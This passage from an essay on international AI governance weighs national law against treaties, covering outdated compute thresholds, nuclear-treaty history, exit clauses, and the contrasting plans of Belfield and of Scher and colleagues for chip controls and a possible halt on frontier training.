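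Fast progress also makes existing rules out of date. California's definition of a frontier model uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which dates from 2023. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, a developer in late 2026 could match a 2023 model trained at that threshold with about a twenty-seventh of the computing, and the definition would miss the new model. A treaty signed in 2023 with the same threshold would have had the same defect and been harder to amend. Speed is therefore a reason to start early and to avoid writing current thresholds into a treaty.

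### How far national law can reach

Optimists can reply that national law may be enough because few companies and countries build frontier AI. Belfield estimated in 2024 that governments would need to watch only the five to ten largest companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

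*Beyond Training* (2026) offers some support for this reply. It assesses twenty ways of governing AI after training, when companies run their models for users. A country acting alone could use sixteen of them, and the main obstacle to the other four is that nobody has fully built them yet. The main weakness of national law is that a determined company can run its models in another country. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that companies may relocate to avoid strict rules.

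Relocation is less of a problem for training, which needs huge data centres and scarce chips. The larger problem is that the United States and China both have leading developers, and neither country's laws can stop the other's developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

The small number of developers would also make a treaty easier to reach, because fewer parties would be essential. The 1910 aviation conference had to satisfy nineteen states, while two states could settle much of an AI agreement. So having few developers makes national law look more adequate without making an international agreement look less feasible.

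### Treaties that come too early

Another reply is that an early treaty may fail or lock in bad rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international atomic control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of the 1960s became possible only after each superpower could threaten the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

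Waiting has risks too. Another work in Hatz's review describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when people seriously discussed giving the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Cold War rivalry, secrecy and domestic politics then ended that chance. Rivals may reject an early proposal because they don't yet see a shared interest, but by the time of a later proposal they may have become enemies.

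Bad rules are a greater worry for AI than they were for aviation, because nobody yet knows which safety measures work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less experimentation and slow negotiations among the costs of international coordination. But negotiators can limit the harm from bad rules by making agreements easier to leave or change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which favours such an agreement, describes the exit terms of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. The treaty was limited to 15 years, with an optional five-year extension, and a member could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Such terms help with outdated rules, though easy withdrawal also weakens good ones. ICAN had another way to keep rules current, which was to amend its technical annexes by vote.

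### Domestic regulation first, or an agreement first?

Belfield's plan starts with domestic regulation and adds international institutions in stages. National AI safety institutes would test models and agree on common methods, and the AI summits would turn shared thresholds into standards. An international agency would then check whether companies kept their promises, first by reading what they publish and later by monitoring and inspecting data centres.

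A separate agreement on chips would give the agency leverage. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's standards. Companies need new chips every few years to stay competitive, so a country could not stockpile chips and then ignore the rules. In the last part of the plan, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies.

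The plan assumes that competition will make governments want shared standards, because a country with strict rules does not want others to undercut it. Belfield does not expect this incentive to overcome the rivalry with China. The agency would more likely consist of American allies, because the US fears Chinese spying and China objects to the export controls on chips.

The record since 2024 supports this only partly. The safety institutes formed a network, but the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The American institute now has instructions to guard against "burdensome" foreign rules, so in this case competition has made a government resist other countries' standards. Belfield also assumes that progress depends heavily on computing power, and accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the plan. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor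 of three each year, countries without the best chips will be able to train models that once required them, though not the most advanced ones. Control over chips should therefore still give the allies some leverage over the most advanced models, but less over those a few years behind.

Scher and colleagues want an international agreement before anyone trains much more capable models. The United States and China would lead it, and its central rules would be strict:

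- No one could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, which is below the level of several models already in use in 2025.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- No one could keep more than 16 advanced chips together outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000.
- Members would prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks.

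The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms would otherwise keep reducing the computing needed to build dangerous AI, until consumer computers were enough. They also accept that the agreement would delay useful AI and give up the American lead.

They are more pessimistic about competition than Belfield. They argue that if only cautious countries stop, the others will carry on, so a halt "must extend to all countries". Because they expect governments to distrust one another, the agreement relies on inspections and intelligence rather than promises. But they are more optimistic that fear can lead to agreement. They think American and Chinese leaders who understood the danger would agree to stop, and that the two countries could then persuade or pressure nearly everyone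 else. The 1946 atomic plan is a reason for doubt, because the Americans and the Soviets both understood what the bomb could do and still failed to agree.

Both plans would begin with modest steps. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for a full agreement and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. The plans differ mainly on whether China must be included from the start. Belfield expects a clear allied lead to reduce the pressure to race and leave time for safety testing. That is plausible if chip controls keep China years behind. If the lead is only about six months, the allies could not slow down for long without losing it, which makes the case for including China early much stronger.
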